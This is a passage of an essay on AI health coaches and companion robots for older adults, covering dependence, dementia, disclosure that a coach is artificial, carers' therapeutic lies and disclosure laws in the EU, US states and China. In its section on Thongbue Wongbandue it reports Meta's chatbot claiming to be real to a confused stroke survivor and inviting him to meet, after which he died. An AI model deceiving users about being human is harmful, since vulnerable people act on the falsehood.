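The same study is evidence that older people are not easily taken in. The researchers offered a free Hyodol, an earlier version with recorded phrases, to 41 Korean Americans in their late sixties or older. Six returned it within a week, and another eleven did so after four months. Some were too busy for it, and others disliked its sudden noises. One adored it at first, but then noticed that "it repeats the same words. Then I realize it's a robot." Several thought it would better suit someone who was housebound.

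Older people often resent being treated as gullible, too. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which older adults found a robot's unprompted remarks intrusive or patronising. In *User Requirements Analysis of an Embodied Conversational Agent for Coaching Older Adults* (Santini, Stara and colleagues, 2021), participants aged 55 and over wanted a sympathetic coach that was neither directive nor patronising.

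Another objection, a moral one, is that treating older users differently because of their age assumes they are less able to decide what is good for them. Nobody proposes to assess a man of 40 for dependence because he talks to his dog every evening and would be heartbroken to lose it. On this view, the family or doctor of a woman of 80 should have some evidence of harm, such as friends she no longer sees, before they question her attachment to an artificial coach.

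I think this objection is right about age, but the worry remains because people can become dependent on something without being fooled by it, as smokers do with cigarettes. The attached users in these studies generally seem to have known they were using a robot, and some residents who interacted with Pepper called its emotions deceptive but said they didn't mind.

Respecting someone's choice also involves asking what alternatives she had. Bang's daughter lives far away and has health problems, so Bang may prefer the doll to people partly because she has few people around her. If a welfare office cut its visits because she had the doll, the argument about replacing human contact would apply, however much she loved it.

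### Age, isolation or cognitive decline?

Age seems to be a poor predictor of dependence. The two residents most attached to Pepper were 72 and 85, in a group with an average age of 76. In the eight-month Hyodol study, the people who talked most and fared worst were in their fifties and early sixties.

Isolation is a more plausible cause, because a lonely person has more to gain from a coach and is closer to having no one else. However, the direct evidence is inconsistent. In the Korean American study, 13 of the 24 people who kept the Hyodol doll heard from their children once every six months or less, while none of the 11 who returned it after four months had so little contact. But five of the keepers and none of the returners were in touch with their children every day. According to the article's text, keepers spent more time alone, but its table lists 13 hours a day for keepers and 19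 for returners. People also keep a free doll for many reasons other than dependence.

Depression distinguished the two groups more clearly. Nine of the 24 keepers reported a diagnosis of depression, compared with none of the eleven returners. Depressed people may become attached more easily, or they may have found the doll more helpful. In the larger Korean study, though, the 14 users whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depression did not improve significantly. A depressed person might hold on to a coach that isn't treating her depression, so her doctor should ask about both the coach and the depression.

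Researchers know least about dependence in people with cognitive decline, partly because studies often exclude them. Van Maris and colleagues excluded two residents with low scores on a cognitive test. They note that people with mild cognitive impairment in an earlier study rated a robot more favourably on almost every measure than their own participants did, but the two studies used different robots and activities. Mild impairment doesn't necessarily stop people from seeing the risk of dependence. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes interviews with 17 older people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a language-model robot. Participants raised the concern that it might replace human contact.

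Cognitive decline probably increases the danger of deferring to the coach more than any other factor. A lonely woman who loves her coach can still notice when it is wrong if her memory is good. If her memory is failing, she may rely on it to tell her whether she has taken her tablets, and she may take them twice if it mistakenly reminds her twice.

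## What if a user cannot understand or remember the disclosure?

A woman who takes her tablets twice because her coach reminded her twice may also have forgotten that the coach is a program. Someone may have told her when she got the coach in January, and she may have understood. The disclosure helps her in March only if she believed it, remembers it and thinks of it when deciding whether to follow the coach's advice. Dementia can interfere with any of these steps, and so can a stroke that damages language or attention.

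A user may see the notice only once, but she hears the coach's friendly voice every day, and each conversation can seem like fresh evidence that she is talking to a person. London, Razin and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*. To set up a digital assistant's reminders, people with mild cognitive impairment have to anticipate what they will forget, which takes the same abilities the assistant is supposed to make up for. Similarly, the people who most need a disclosure notice are the least likely to understand or remember it.

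Repeating the notice might help a user with dementia, but it could also upset her. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, explain that carers try to keep people with early dementia in touch with reality, for instance by telling them the date or time. In later stages, such reminders can cause distress. Suppose the widow with the health coach now has moderate dementia and thinks the coach is Anna, her nurse. If she forgets each correction within minutes, she learns with every reminder, as if for the first time, that Anna isn't there.

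Little is known about how badly people take such news. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia met robots, many of them shaped like animals. Only seven studies described how staff introduced the robot. In four of these, staff said clearly that it was a robot. In two they left the matter open, and in one a caregiver introduced it much like a human baby. None of the 26 studies reported telling participants afterwards what they had been talking to or stroking.

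### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In March 2025 a man died after setting out to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. It was a social chatbot, not a health coach, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, presented it as an "older sister and confidante". Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and interviews with the family.

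Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. He recovered physically from a stroke in 2017 but could no longer concentrate well enough to cook. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the earliest appointment was three months away. He spent many evenings messaging friends in Thailand on Facebook Messenger, where he also came across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot with a picture of a young woman.

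The chat displayed these labels:

- At the top was the text "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The bot's first few messages pushed it off the screen.
- Beneath Billie's name, in smaller type, were the letters "AI".
- Beside the picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic.

The check mark presumably meant that the account belonged to Meta, but a confused man could easily have thought it meant that Billie was a real woman.

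The bot's messages contradicted the two AI labels. Wongbandue told the bot he had had a stroke and was confused. It said it had feelings for him and proposed meeting. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" Then it gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

On 25 March he packed a suitcase. Linda feared that someone was luring him to the city to rob him. She argued with him, put their daughter Julie on the phone, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him from leaving. That evening he hurried off to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. Julie first realised that Billie was an AI, and told her mother, when the family looked through his messages the day after the fall.

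Meta declined to comment on the death. Its internal rules for chatbots, which Reuters reviewed, ran to more than 200 pages but did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings. A companion article, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved those rules. So the bot may not have broken any company rule by saying that it was real. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters were still claiming to be real.

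It isn't clear whether Wongbandue ever read the labels. Julie thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the bot hadn't said it was real. That seems plausible, because he doubted it enough to keep asking, and he could have understood a true answer then without remembering a label that had scrolled off the screen. But he might not have believed the answer, or might have forgotten it by morning.

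A health coach has no reason to flirt or invite anyone to an apartment, so it is unlikely to repeat this exact sequence. But it could easily have the same flaws that made the labels useless. Its notice may scroll out of sight, and a language model may contradict the notice unless its designers prevent this. Users may also tell a coach that they have had a stroke and get confused, and a health service has even more reason than Meta to act on that. A user who believes the coach is a nurse might report chest pain and wait for the nurse to come instead of calling an ambulance.

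### What people expect to want

Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, asked people in advance how they would feel about such a mistake. Their survey, from June 2020, covered 825 members of an online research panel in Oregon, 60% of them over 64. It showed pictures of two talking robots, one of them ElliQ. Respondents then imagined having dementia and said how comfortable they would be with their "primary support person letting you believe" that an artificial companion was "a real human". They answered as follows:

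| | Everyone | 65 and over | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 43.6% | 48.9% | 35.7% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 25.7% | 24.1% | 28.0% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 21.9% | 20.2% | 24.5% |
| Very comfortable | 8.8% | 6.9% | 11.8% |

Of all respondents, 69% were uncomfortable with the idea, as were 73% of the older group. Women were less comfortable than men, and people highly confident with computers were more comfortable than others. The 201 people who reported memory problems did not differ significantly from the rest.

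These answers count against assuming that people with dementia wouldn't mind. But none of the respondents had dementia, and nearly all were white and well off. Some of those who disliked the idea of a false belief might also have accepted it if the question had included the alternative, that hearing the truth would upset them several times a day. And the question was about a carer who doesn't correct a mistake, which many people would probably find easier to forgive than a machine that claims to be human.

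Professionals disagree too. For *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (2019), Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy who worked in dementia and old-age care. Some worried that a robot shaped like a person or pet deceives people with dementia even if nobody lies about it. One doctor felt that by using robots "I somehow deceive humans". The doctor didn't object to giving a patient a stuffed toy, but thought presenting a robotic seal as something more was an affront to dignity.

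Another interviewee saw no ethical problem as long as the patient felt comfortable and the robot didn't replace people. After all, nobody accuses adults of betraying a child who plays with a toy car. But the child usually knows the car is a toy, and a toy car doesn't give advice about medication.

### Comforting untruths from carers

Carers already deceive people with dementia, often out of kindness. When someone asks where her dead parents are, a carer may say "they'll come tomorrow". Cox and colleagues call this therapeutic lying if it is for the benefit of the person with dementia and not the carer. Wang and colleagues describe a ranking by Rebecca Dresser that starts with distraction and changing the subject and ends with outright lies, which she would allow only as a last resort to protect the person from harm. They also mention a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye.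 He began telling her he was going shopping, which reassured her that he would soon be back.

Staff use robots in similar ways. Thirteen studies in Wang's review reported what facilitators said about the robot during sessions. Facilitators kept up the illusion that it was alive in five studies and gave more neutral or truthful explanations in eight, with three studies in both groups. In one of those three, a care worker explained that a robotic seal had sensors in its whiskers, but staff also spoke of the seal as loving the person. In a different study, a carer coaxed someone out of bed by saying the robot cat was waiting.

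In *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit*, Dreiman considers whether a machine could tell such untruths itself. Sam, who is 85 and has dementia, asks his AI assistant when his mother is coming to visit. She died decades ago, and reminding him would make him sad and angry. Dreiman thinks the assistant may deceive Sam, but should first try to avoid the question or change the subject. Charlotte, who is 95 and has lost much of her cognitive capacity, has questions about an operation she needs. Dreiman thinks the assistant must not deceive her, even if honest answers might lead her to refuse the operation. Dreiman's rule is that deception is never warranted when it could greatly affect someone's care. In other cases it is rarely warranted, and only for people with low cognitive ability.

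Much of what a health coach discusses, such as medication and falls, could greatly affect someone's care. Under Dreiman's rule, the coach might comfort the widow about her mother, but it could not hide a side effect from her. The question "Are you a nurse?" seems closer to Charlotte's case than to Sam's, because the widow may rely on the answer to decide whether help is already on its way.

There are other reasons to give a coach less freedom to deceive than a carer. A carer can see from someone's face that a story is making things worse, and try something else. Cox and colleagues doubt that a robot could reliably tell whom it may deceive and who would do better with the truth. They also point out that a therapeutic lie can stop working after repeated use, so carers have to think of new ones, and a program allowed to invent lies might do harm. Some deception also happens because care homes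 are short of staff. A coach doesn't have that excuse, because it has time to change the subject gently as often as needed.

Suppose the widow mistakes the coach for Anna and asks, "Are you coming today?" The coach could reply, "No, I'm a computer program", which is true but may upset her. "Yes, this afternoon" would comfort her at first, but she might later wait at the door for a visit that won't happen. Or the coach could say, "Anna comes on Monday. Shall we listen to some music before lunch?" If Anna does come on Mondays, this is true and kind, though it doesn't correct the widow's belief that she is talking to Anna.

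Some ethicists would still count that silence as deception that needs justifying. *Justifying Clinical Deception* responds to Abram Brummett and Erica Salter, who argue that clinicians may sometimes deceive patients but must justify doing so. It disputes their claim that telling a lie needs more justification than leaving something out. The widow's case supports both sides. When she is only asking about visits, leaving her mistake uncorrected does little harm, and a false promise could do more. But if she says she feels faint and asks "Anna" to come upstairs, silence would be as dangerous as a lie. The coach would have to tell her that no nurse is in the house and call for help.

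### Matthias's four conditions

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), asked when a robot may mislead people about what it is capable of. He was concerned with users who know little about robots and tend to overestimate them, such as older people who talk to a machine in care. He argued from the value of trust and autonomy to four conditions, which Cox and colleagues summarise. The deception must:

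1. be in the patient's best interests;
2. increase the patient's autonomy;
3. not lead to harm;
4. be transparent.

If a deception meets all four conditions, Matthias thinks it is permissible and sometimes the right thing to do. The conditions rule out Billie's claim to be real, for example, because it served no interest of Wongbandue's and helped persuade him to go out in the dark.

Telling someone that a robot cat is waiting for her to get up is a harder case. Getting up is probably good for her, but the carer who decides this may also have a schedule to keep. Similarly, a company judging whether its coach's lies are good for users would have money at stake. The story may also increase her autonomy in one sense, because she does more for herself once she is out of bed, but reduce it in another, because she got up for a reason that someone invented.

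Harm is hard to rule out in advance because people with dementia have better and worse days. On a better day, the widow might work out that her "nurse" was a program and then stop trusting the real Anna.

The transparency condition causes the most trouble, because a pretence the widow can see through hardly deceives her, while one she can't see through is transparent only to her family and the staff. They may be able to stop abuses, but she knows no more than before. Cox and colleagues add a practical complaint that the conditions don't settle which tactics a robot may use. A carer who distracts someone with photographs while washing her and a carer who invents a visitor could both claim to meet them.

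The transparency condition makes more sense if the widow learned about the pretence earlier, while she could still understand it, and agreed to it.

### Who can agree for her?

Most of Wangmo's interviewees favoured advance directives, in which people state what technology they would accept if they later lost the ability to decide. One interviewee compared this to saying now whether you would want someone to find you if you were lost in a forest. A directive about a health coach could state whether carers may let the user think it is a person, and whether the coach may change the subject when correcting her would upset her.

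An advance directive protects the wishes a person had when signing it, but people may not know how they will feel later. Several of Berridge's respondents said they couldn't predict this, and 16 expected that with dementia they would have no opinion or wouldn't care. Wangmo's interviewees thought signs of agitation or discomfort should be able to cancel earlier consent. It is less clear whether contentment should cancel an earlier refusal. Suppose the widow once wrote, "Never let me believe that a machine is a person", and is now calm only when she thinks Anna is talking. Her carers should at least try honest ways of calming her, such as a phone call from the real Anna, before they set her refusal aside.

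Directives also come too late for many people. Wongbandue was still waiting for his screening.

If someone has left no instructions, a proxy, often a relative with legal authority, can decide. The interviewees said that proxies should understand what the device does and choose what the patient would have wanted. This protects people who never thought about artificial coaches while they were well. But a daughter who feels guilty about rarely visiting may be relieved that her mother thinks Anna is always there. The daughter's signature may also protect the company from complaints. Signing doesn't inform her mother, so it can't replace asking her. Someone who can't weigh up a decision about the future can still say "I don't like this robot", and one of Wangmo's interviewees insisted that others must respect that.

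Telling the family also gives the information to someone who can remember it. Linda Wongbandue spent a whole day trying to protect her husband from an imagined robber. If she had known about Billie, she could have shown him the letters "AI" under its name or blocked the account, although he might have gone anyway.

To help the widow, relatives need to know that the coach is artificial, that she may think otherwise, and how to switch it off or reach the people who run it. They don't need to read her conversations. Not everyone has relatives who can help, as London and colleagues note, and some people who do would find their involvement intrusive. In those cases, the clinic that supplies the coach could give the job to a particular member of staff, who might well be Anna.

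## How and when should users be told, and what do laws require?

Designers can tell users that a health coach is artificial through a notice at the start, a permanent on-screen label, truthful answers to direct questions, periodic reminders, or an appearance that nobody would mistake for human. Most users who notice the disclosure can remember it, and a relative or nurse can remember it for those who forget. However, each method fails to inform some users, and current laws rely mostly on notices and reminders.

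### Notices, labels and answers

A notice at the start reaches users before they confide anything or follow any advice. But they can easily miss or doubt it, as more than a quarter of the people who talked to Ellie, the animated interviewer, apparently did.

The wording of a disclosure matters as much as its timing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list several kinds of notice that are not enough on their own, including a statement in the terms and conditions and an invisible watermark. Calling the program an "assistant" is too vague, since people can be assistants too. "This system uses LLMs" is accurate, but it helps only readers who know what an LLM is and conclude that nobody is typing. The Commission's own example is "You are interacting with an AI system". For a health coach, "I'm a computer program,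 not a nurse" might be even better, because mistaking the program for a nurse would matter most.

A permanent label doesn't scroll away, but people stop noticing things they see every day ("banner blindness"). Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet the chatbot despite the small "AI" beneath its name. Many older users also talk to a coach through a speaker or a doll, which has no screen. For voice systems, the European Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start of the conversation. A distinctive tone can help people with poor eyesight, but it isn't enough by itself.

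A truthful answer to "Are you real?" comes when the user wants to know, so she doesn't have to remember an earlier notice. But someone who is sure she is talking to a nurse has no reason to ask. The European Commission therefore expects a system to say that it is artificial both when a user asks and when the conversation suggests she is confused, for instance because she thanks the coach for visiting last week. Taken literally, this would rule out gently changing the subject when a user with dementia mistakes the coach for her nurse, even if the truth would upset her.

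Truthful answers are also harder to guarantee than labels, because a label is fixed text, while a language model writes a new answer each time and may write a false one, as Meta's chatbot did. If a coach gives a false answer once in 200 times, a user who asks once a week has about a 23% chance of getting at least one false answer in a year. Designers can look for such failures before release by asking the question in many ways ("Is that Anna?", "Do you have children?"), including at the end of long conversations.

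Reminders help people who forget, but the usual intervals don't suit health coaching. New York requires a reminder every three hours during a continuing conversation with an AI companion, and China requires a notice about usage time after two hours. Someone who talks to a companion all evening would see these, but the older people who tried the EMPATHIC coach talked to it for only five to ten minutes at a time. In sessions that short, a user would never see a reminder that depended on three hours without a break. Even if the time were added up across sessions, someone who talks to her coach for five minutes a day would see a reminder only every 36 days.

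A coach could instead remind users that it is artificial when that affects what they should do. If a user mentions chest pain, the coach could reply, "I'm a computer program, and no nurse is reading this. Please call an ambulance now." This is more useful than a reminder at nine every morning. But the program has to recognise when a reminder is needed, and a user who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion might not trigger one.

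### Should a coach look artificial?

Users can see that a cartoon coach is artificial without having to read or remember a notice. Dijana Petrovska-Delacretaz, a voice-recognition specialist who worked on EMPATHIC, preferred coaches that are "clearly not human". In I'MTech's *AI to assist the elderly*, she says that an avatar resembling a real person, or even a loved one, could disturb or confuse an older user. The team considered a cat, a hamster and a dragon as well as human characters.

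Her colleague Patrick Horain gave a different reason for avoiding realistic faces: the uncanny valley, an effect in which the slightest fault makes an almost human face disturbing. Better graphics could solve Horain's problem but would make Petrovska-Delacretaz's worse, because a flawless human face is the easiest to mistake for a person.

*Age-Related Differences in the Evaluation of a Virtual Health Agent’s Appearance* (Straßmann, Krämer and colleagues, 2020) reported an experiment with 46 older adults (average age 71) and 84 students (average age 24). Each participant spent 15 to 20 minutes filling in a health diary and a calendar with help from a talking program. Some saw a cartoon person, some a more realistic person and some a cartoon robot, and the rest only heard a voice. A hidden operator controlled the program, but the researchers told participants that it worked by itself and told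 them the truth afterwards.

The age groups differed most on the cartoon person. Older adults trusted it more than students did (3.79 vs. 2.19 out of 5), were more willing to use it (3.58 vs. 2.19) and felt a closer bond with it (3.57 vs. 2.58). The groups didn't differ significantly on any of these measures for the realistic person or the robot.

Older adults also trusted the cartoon person more than the realistic person (2.44) or the robot (2.62). But only about a dozen of them met each version, and Straßmann and colleagues tested the differences between age groups, not these differences between versions. Participants also didn't find the "realistic" person more realistic than the cartoon one, so the experiment is weak evidence about realism.

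These results are mildly encouraging for designers who fear that an obviously artificial coach will put older people off, but they give little reason to think that such an appearance will keep users from becoming attached. Older adults reported the closest bond with the voice alone (3.73) and nearly as close a bond with the cartoon person.

Everyone in the experiment believed they were talking to a machine, so the experiment can't show whether a cartoon face would help someone who believed they were talking to a person realize their mistake. It also involved a single conversation, with a human operator who understood people better than the software of the time could. The older group included people as young as 51, and everyone in it could travel to a laboratory.

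Some older people may find a cartoon insulting. In earlier interviews that Straßmann and colleagues cite, seniors said cartoon characters were for children. Offering a choice of faces would be safer than giving everyone the hamster.

An artificial appearance can also give a false impression, as it does when a technician is speaking through care.coach's animated dog.

### The main disclosure laws

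Lawmakers have begun to require some of these methods. The table lists the disclosure duties to adults that matter most for a health coach as of December 2026.

| Law and starting date | Who must act | What they must tell users, and when | Does it cover a health coach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act, Article 50(1) (August 2026) | Provider | That they are interacting with AI, by the first interaction at the latest | Yes, if it uses AI and this isn't obvious |
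| California, companion chatbots (January 2026) | Operator | That the chatbot is not human, if it would otherwise mislead a reasonable person | If it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| California, patient communications (January 2025) | Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices | That AI generated the message, and how to reach a person | If a health service uses it to write to patients about their health |
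| New York, AI companions (November 2025) | Operator | That they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours | If it simulates a continuing relationship |
| Utah, mental health chatbots (May 2025) | Supplier | That it is AI, before first use, after seven days' absence and when asked | Only if it offers or seems to offer help with mental health |
| China, human-like AI services (July 2026) | Provider | That they are interacting with AI, with an extra alert if they seem dependent | If it offers sustained emotional interaction |

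The European law is the broadest because it applies to conversations on any subject. The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A provider outside the EU has the same duty if it sells the system there. The law would cover the WhatsApp walking coach, since it runs on a language model and exchanges messages directly with users. It might not cover Laura, because the European Commission excludes simple rule-based replies from its definition of AI.

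Providers don't have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious, but the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. It applies only when an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt". A provider can't rely on it if the system is open to the public and some users are elderly or disabled. So a company can't skip disclosure by claiming that everyone knows its WhatsApp coach is a bot.

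One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough under the guidelines, but the European Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for elderly users, for health advice and for systems that people may become attached to. A sympathetic health coach for older people fits all three. European consumer law may also require a company to disclose the AI before a customer signs up, even if it is obvious that the service uses AI, and the Commission names virtual coaching as an example.

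The EU's duty to tell people that they are talking to AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU delayed a separate labelling rule, which requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Companies whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add these marks.

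Breaking it can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

Unlike the law, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their formal adoption until translations were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

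Article 50(3) imposes another duty when a coach reads emotions from a user's face or voice, as EMPATHIC's designers intended. A clinic, or anyone else using such a system professionally, must tell people that it is operating. This duty probably doesn't apply to the WhatsApp coach, which looks for emotional remarks in text, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice.

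### American laws

American law applies less clearly to health coaches because it mostly regulates companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A coach that asks the widow about her late husband probably qualifies, but one that only plans walks may not, even if it remembers last week's plan. The law exempts some smart speakers, but not those that sustain a relationship or are likely to elicit emotional responses, so a talking companion like ElliQ probably can't use that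 exemption.

Even if a coach qualifies, its operator has to give notice only if the coach would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. This test could leave out users who mistake the coach for a human when a reasonable person wouldn't. In Europe, by contrast, a provider whose likely audience includes elderly people must assume that the average user is less observant and less well informed. Californians injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

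Two other California laws deal with health directly. Assembly Bill 3030, passed in 2024, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. A letter or email must begin with a statement that AI generated it, an online chat must display the statement throughout, and a phone call must include it at the start and the end. Providers must also tell patients how to reach a human. Assembly Bill 489, passed in 2025, bars AI systems from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. It applies outside health services too, for example to a fitness app that calls its chatbot a nurse.

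Assembly Bill 3030 doesn't apply if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. Doctors had checked the AI-written replies in the Duke survey, so a California clinic could send such replies without disclosing that AI wrote them. The European guidelines contain a similar exception for AI drafts that people have "properly reviewed" and sent themselves. Koko's helpers might have met that condition when they rewrote a draft, but not when they approved one after a few seconds. A patient can't tell how carefully a message was reviewed, so she has to trust the service to apply the exception honestly.

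New York's 2025 law concerns systems that simulate a continuing relationship. One sign of such a system is that it asks unprompted emotional questions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank (cited in Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). A sympathetic coach that asks "How did you feel about missing your walk?" might therefore fall under the law, even if its maker never called it a companion. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, says the required reminder also states that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*). A reminder in those words would contradict a coach that claims to be worried.

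Utah's law is one of several on mental health chatbots that Tobey and colleagues list. It probably covers a coach for low mood but not one that only plans walks. The law requires a new notice when a user returns after seven days away or asks, so someone who talks to the coach every day may see one notice when she starts and no others unless she asks.

Some of the laws that take effect in 2027 are stricter. Washington will require companies to stop their chatbots from telling any user that they are human, as one told Wongbandue. Colorado will restrict chatbots from presenting themselves as health care providers or dietitians.

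### Older users and the children's version

New York and California both passed stricter laws for children in 2026 that could also affect adults. New York's, which the governor signed on 28 October, restricts twelve kinds of feature for users under 18, including simulated emotions, flattery and the use of health information that the user revealed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. As Brinsa explains, the law can cover general-purpose assistants, and every user gets the children's version until the operator establishes that they are an adult.

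The restriction on memory is the most likely to affect a health coach. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a bar containing peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child. A 78-year-old who hasn't proved her age might have to remind the coach about her bad hip every morning. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, calls the law deeply flawed and warns that companies may have to restrict tutoring and homework tools.

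According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), California's law of September 2026 requires operators to either determine a user's age or give everyone the children's protections. From July 2027, these include periodic notices that the chatbot is AI, and reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human or capable of emotion. Persistent memory is off by default, and operators can't turn it on for a user whose age they don't know. The law also removes the 2025 law's separate duties towards known minors, which included a reminder every three hours.

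If an operator chooses not to check ages, an older user might therefore get a coach that is more honest but remembers less. These protections are for children, so once the operator knows that she is an adult, it can restore the coach's memory and may also let the coach claim to care.

### China's rules

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", but not task-oriented services such as customer service, work assistance and education. A health coach that comforts a widow therefore seems more likely to be covered than one that only sets step targets. Yang reports that providers must proactively remind users that they are talking to AI, and must show a noticeable alert, such as a pop-up, to anyone who shows signs of excessive dependence. They must also end the service immediately when a user asks, without trying to prolong the conversation.

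A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to encourage older people to name an emergency contact, and would have banned providers from offering them imitations of their relatives. Yang discusses older people's attachment to AI at length but mentions no special provision for them in the final rules. The general alert about dependence would apply to them, but it relies on providers to recognise dependence and interrupt heavy users of their own products.

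### Could reminders do harm?

Lawmakers had serious reasons for acting. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119*, an analysis of the 2026 Californian bill, cites research on how addictive chatbots are and cases in which users harmed or killed themselves. Liu Xiaochun, a Beijing professor quoted by Yang, thinks systems should remind users that they are talking to a machine when they begin to confuse virtual relationships with real ones. Regular reminders are based on the assumption that people will depend less on a chatbot if they keep being told it isn't human.

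Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, disputed that assumption in an opinion paper in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and Higley set out their argument:

1. People who become attached to chatbots generally know that they aren't human, so reminders may not prevent attachment.
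2. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. Reminders might lead them to confide more, which would strengthen the attachment.
3. People who find comfort in a chatbot can also feel sad that it isn't human. Reminders might make this worse, especially for those who have nobody else.
4. In extreme cases, a reminder that the chatbot can't be reached in this reality might encourage someone to try to leave it and join the chatbot.

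The first point has the best support, since Woebot's and Laura's users felt close to programs that openly identified themselves as artificial. But this shows only that people can become attached to a program they know is artificial. They might have become more attached without reminders.

The second point is an inference, and it is in tension with the first. If users learn nothing new from reminders, it is hard to see why reminders would make them confide more. Perhaps a reminder works by bringing a familiar fact to mind, but then it might also weaken some people's attachment. The experiment with Ellie doesn't answer this question, because it compared people with different beliefs and didn't remind anyone of something they already knew.

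The evidence for the third point concerns people's sadness about what their chatbot is, not the effect of a notice. Still, a pop-up could feel cruel to someone who is awake and lonely at three in the morning and already knows that her coach is a program. The fourth point relies partly on the final message of one young person who died by suicide. Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who had written about "shifting" to another reality, but says it isn't clear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other distress caused both. These cases justify care with vulnerable users, but they provide very little evidence about users such as a 78-year-old with a walking coach.

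Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out when companies should send or pause reminders and how to word them. They don't want to abolish reminders. The experiments on repeated labels and on flattering AI offer only indirect evidence, because neither tested how months of reminders affect attached users.

A better test would randomly assign several hundred older people with the same coach to one of three groups. One group would see only the first notice, another would hear a reminder at the start of every conversation, and a third would hear one only when the coach's being artificial affected what they should do. After six months, the researchers would compare attachment, loneliness and contact with other people. They should also ask users who they think is replying.

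That last question matters because reminders have purposes besides preventing attachment. The European Commission wants people to make informed decisions and avoid relying too much on AI. A reminder might leave a user just as fond of her coach but stop her from waiting for it to send a nurse. Laestadius criticizes reminders for people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot", so her criticism doesn't apply to someone who has mistaken the coach for a person.

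### What disclosure rules leave out

A company can give every required notice and still offer a coach that sets impossible targets or replaces a nurse's weekly phone call.

Disclosure rules don't reveal the coach's purposes either, such as its owner's interest in longer conversations. An early version of California's companion law, as described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 243*, would have addressed this more directly by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The final law has no such rule. Legislators also replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted some smart speakers, and the bill lost some of its support as a result, according to a September 2025 California Legislature analysis.

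Some laws do more than require notices. For example, all twelve state companion laws require a plan for responding to users who mention suicide, and Utah restricts the sale of what people tell a mental health chatbot. But telling users that a coach is artificial won't help those who have come to rely on it when the company shuts it down.

The disclosure requirements in the table also don't help users when a technician secretly operates the talking dog, because they require companies to tell users about a machine but not about a hidden person.
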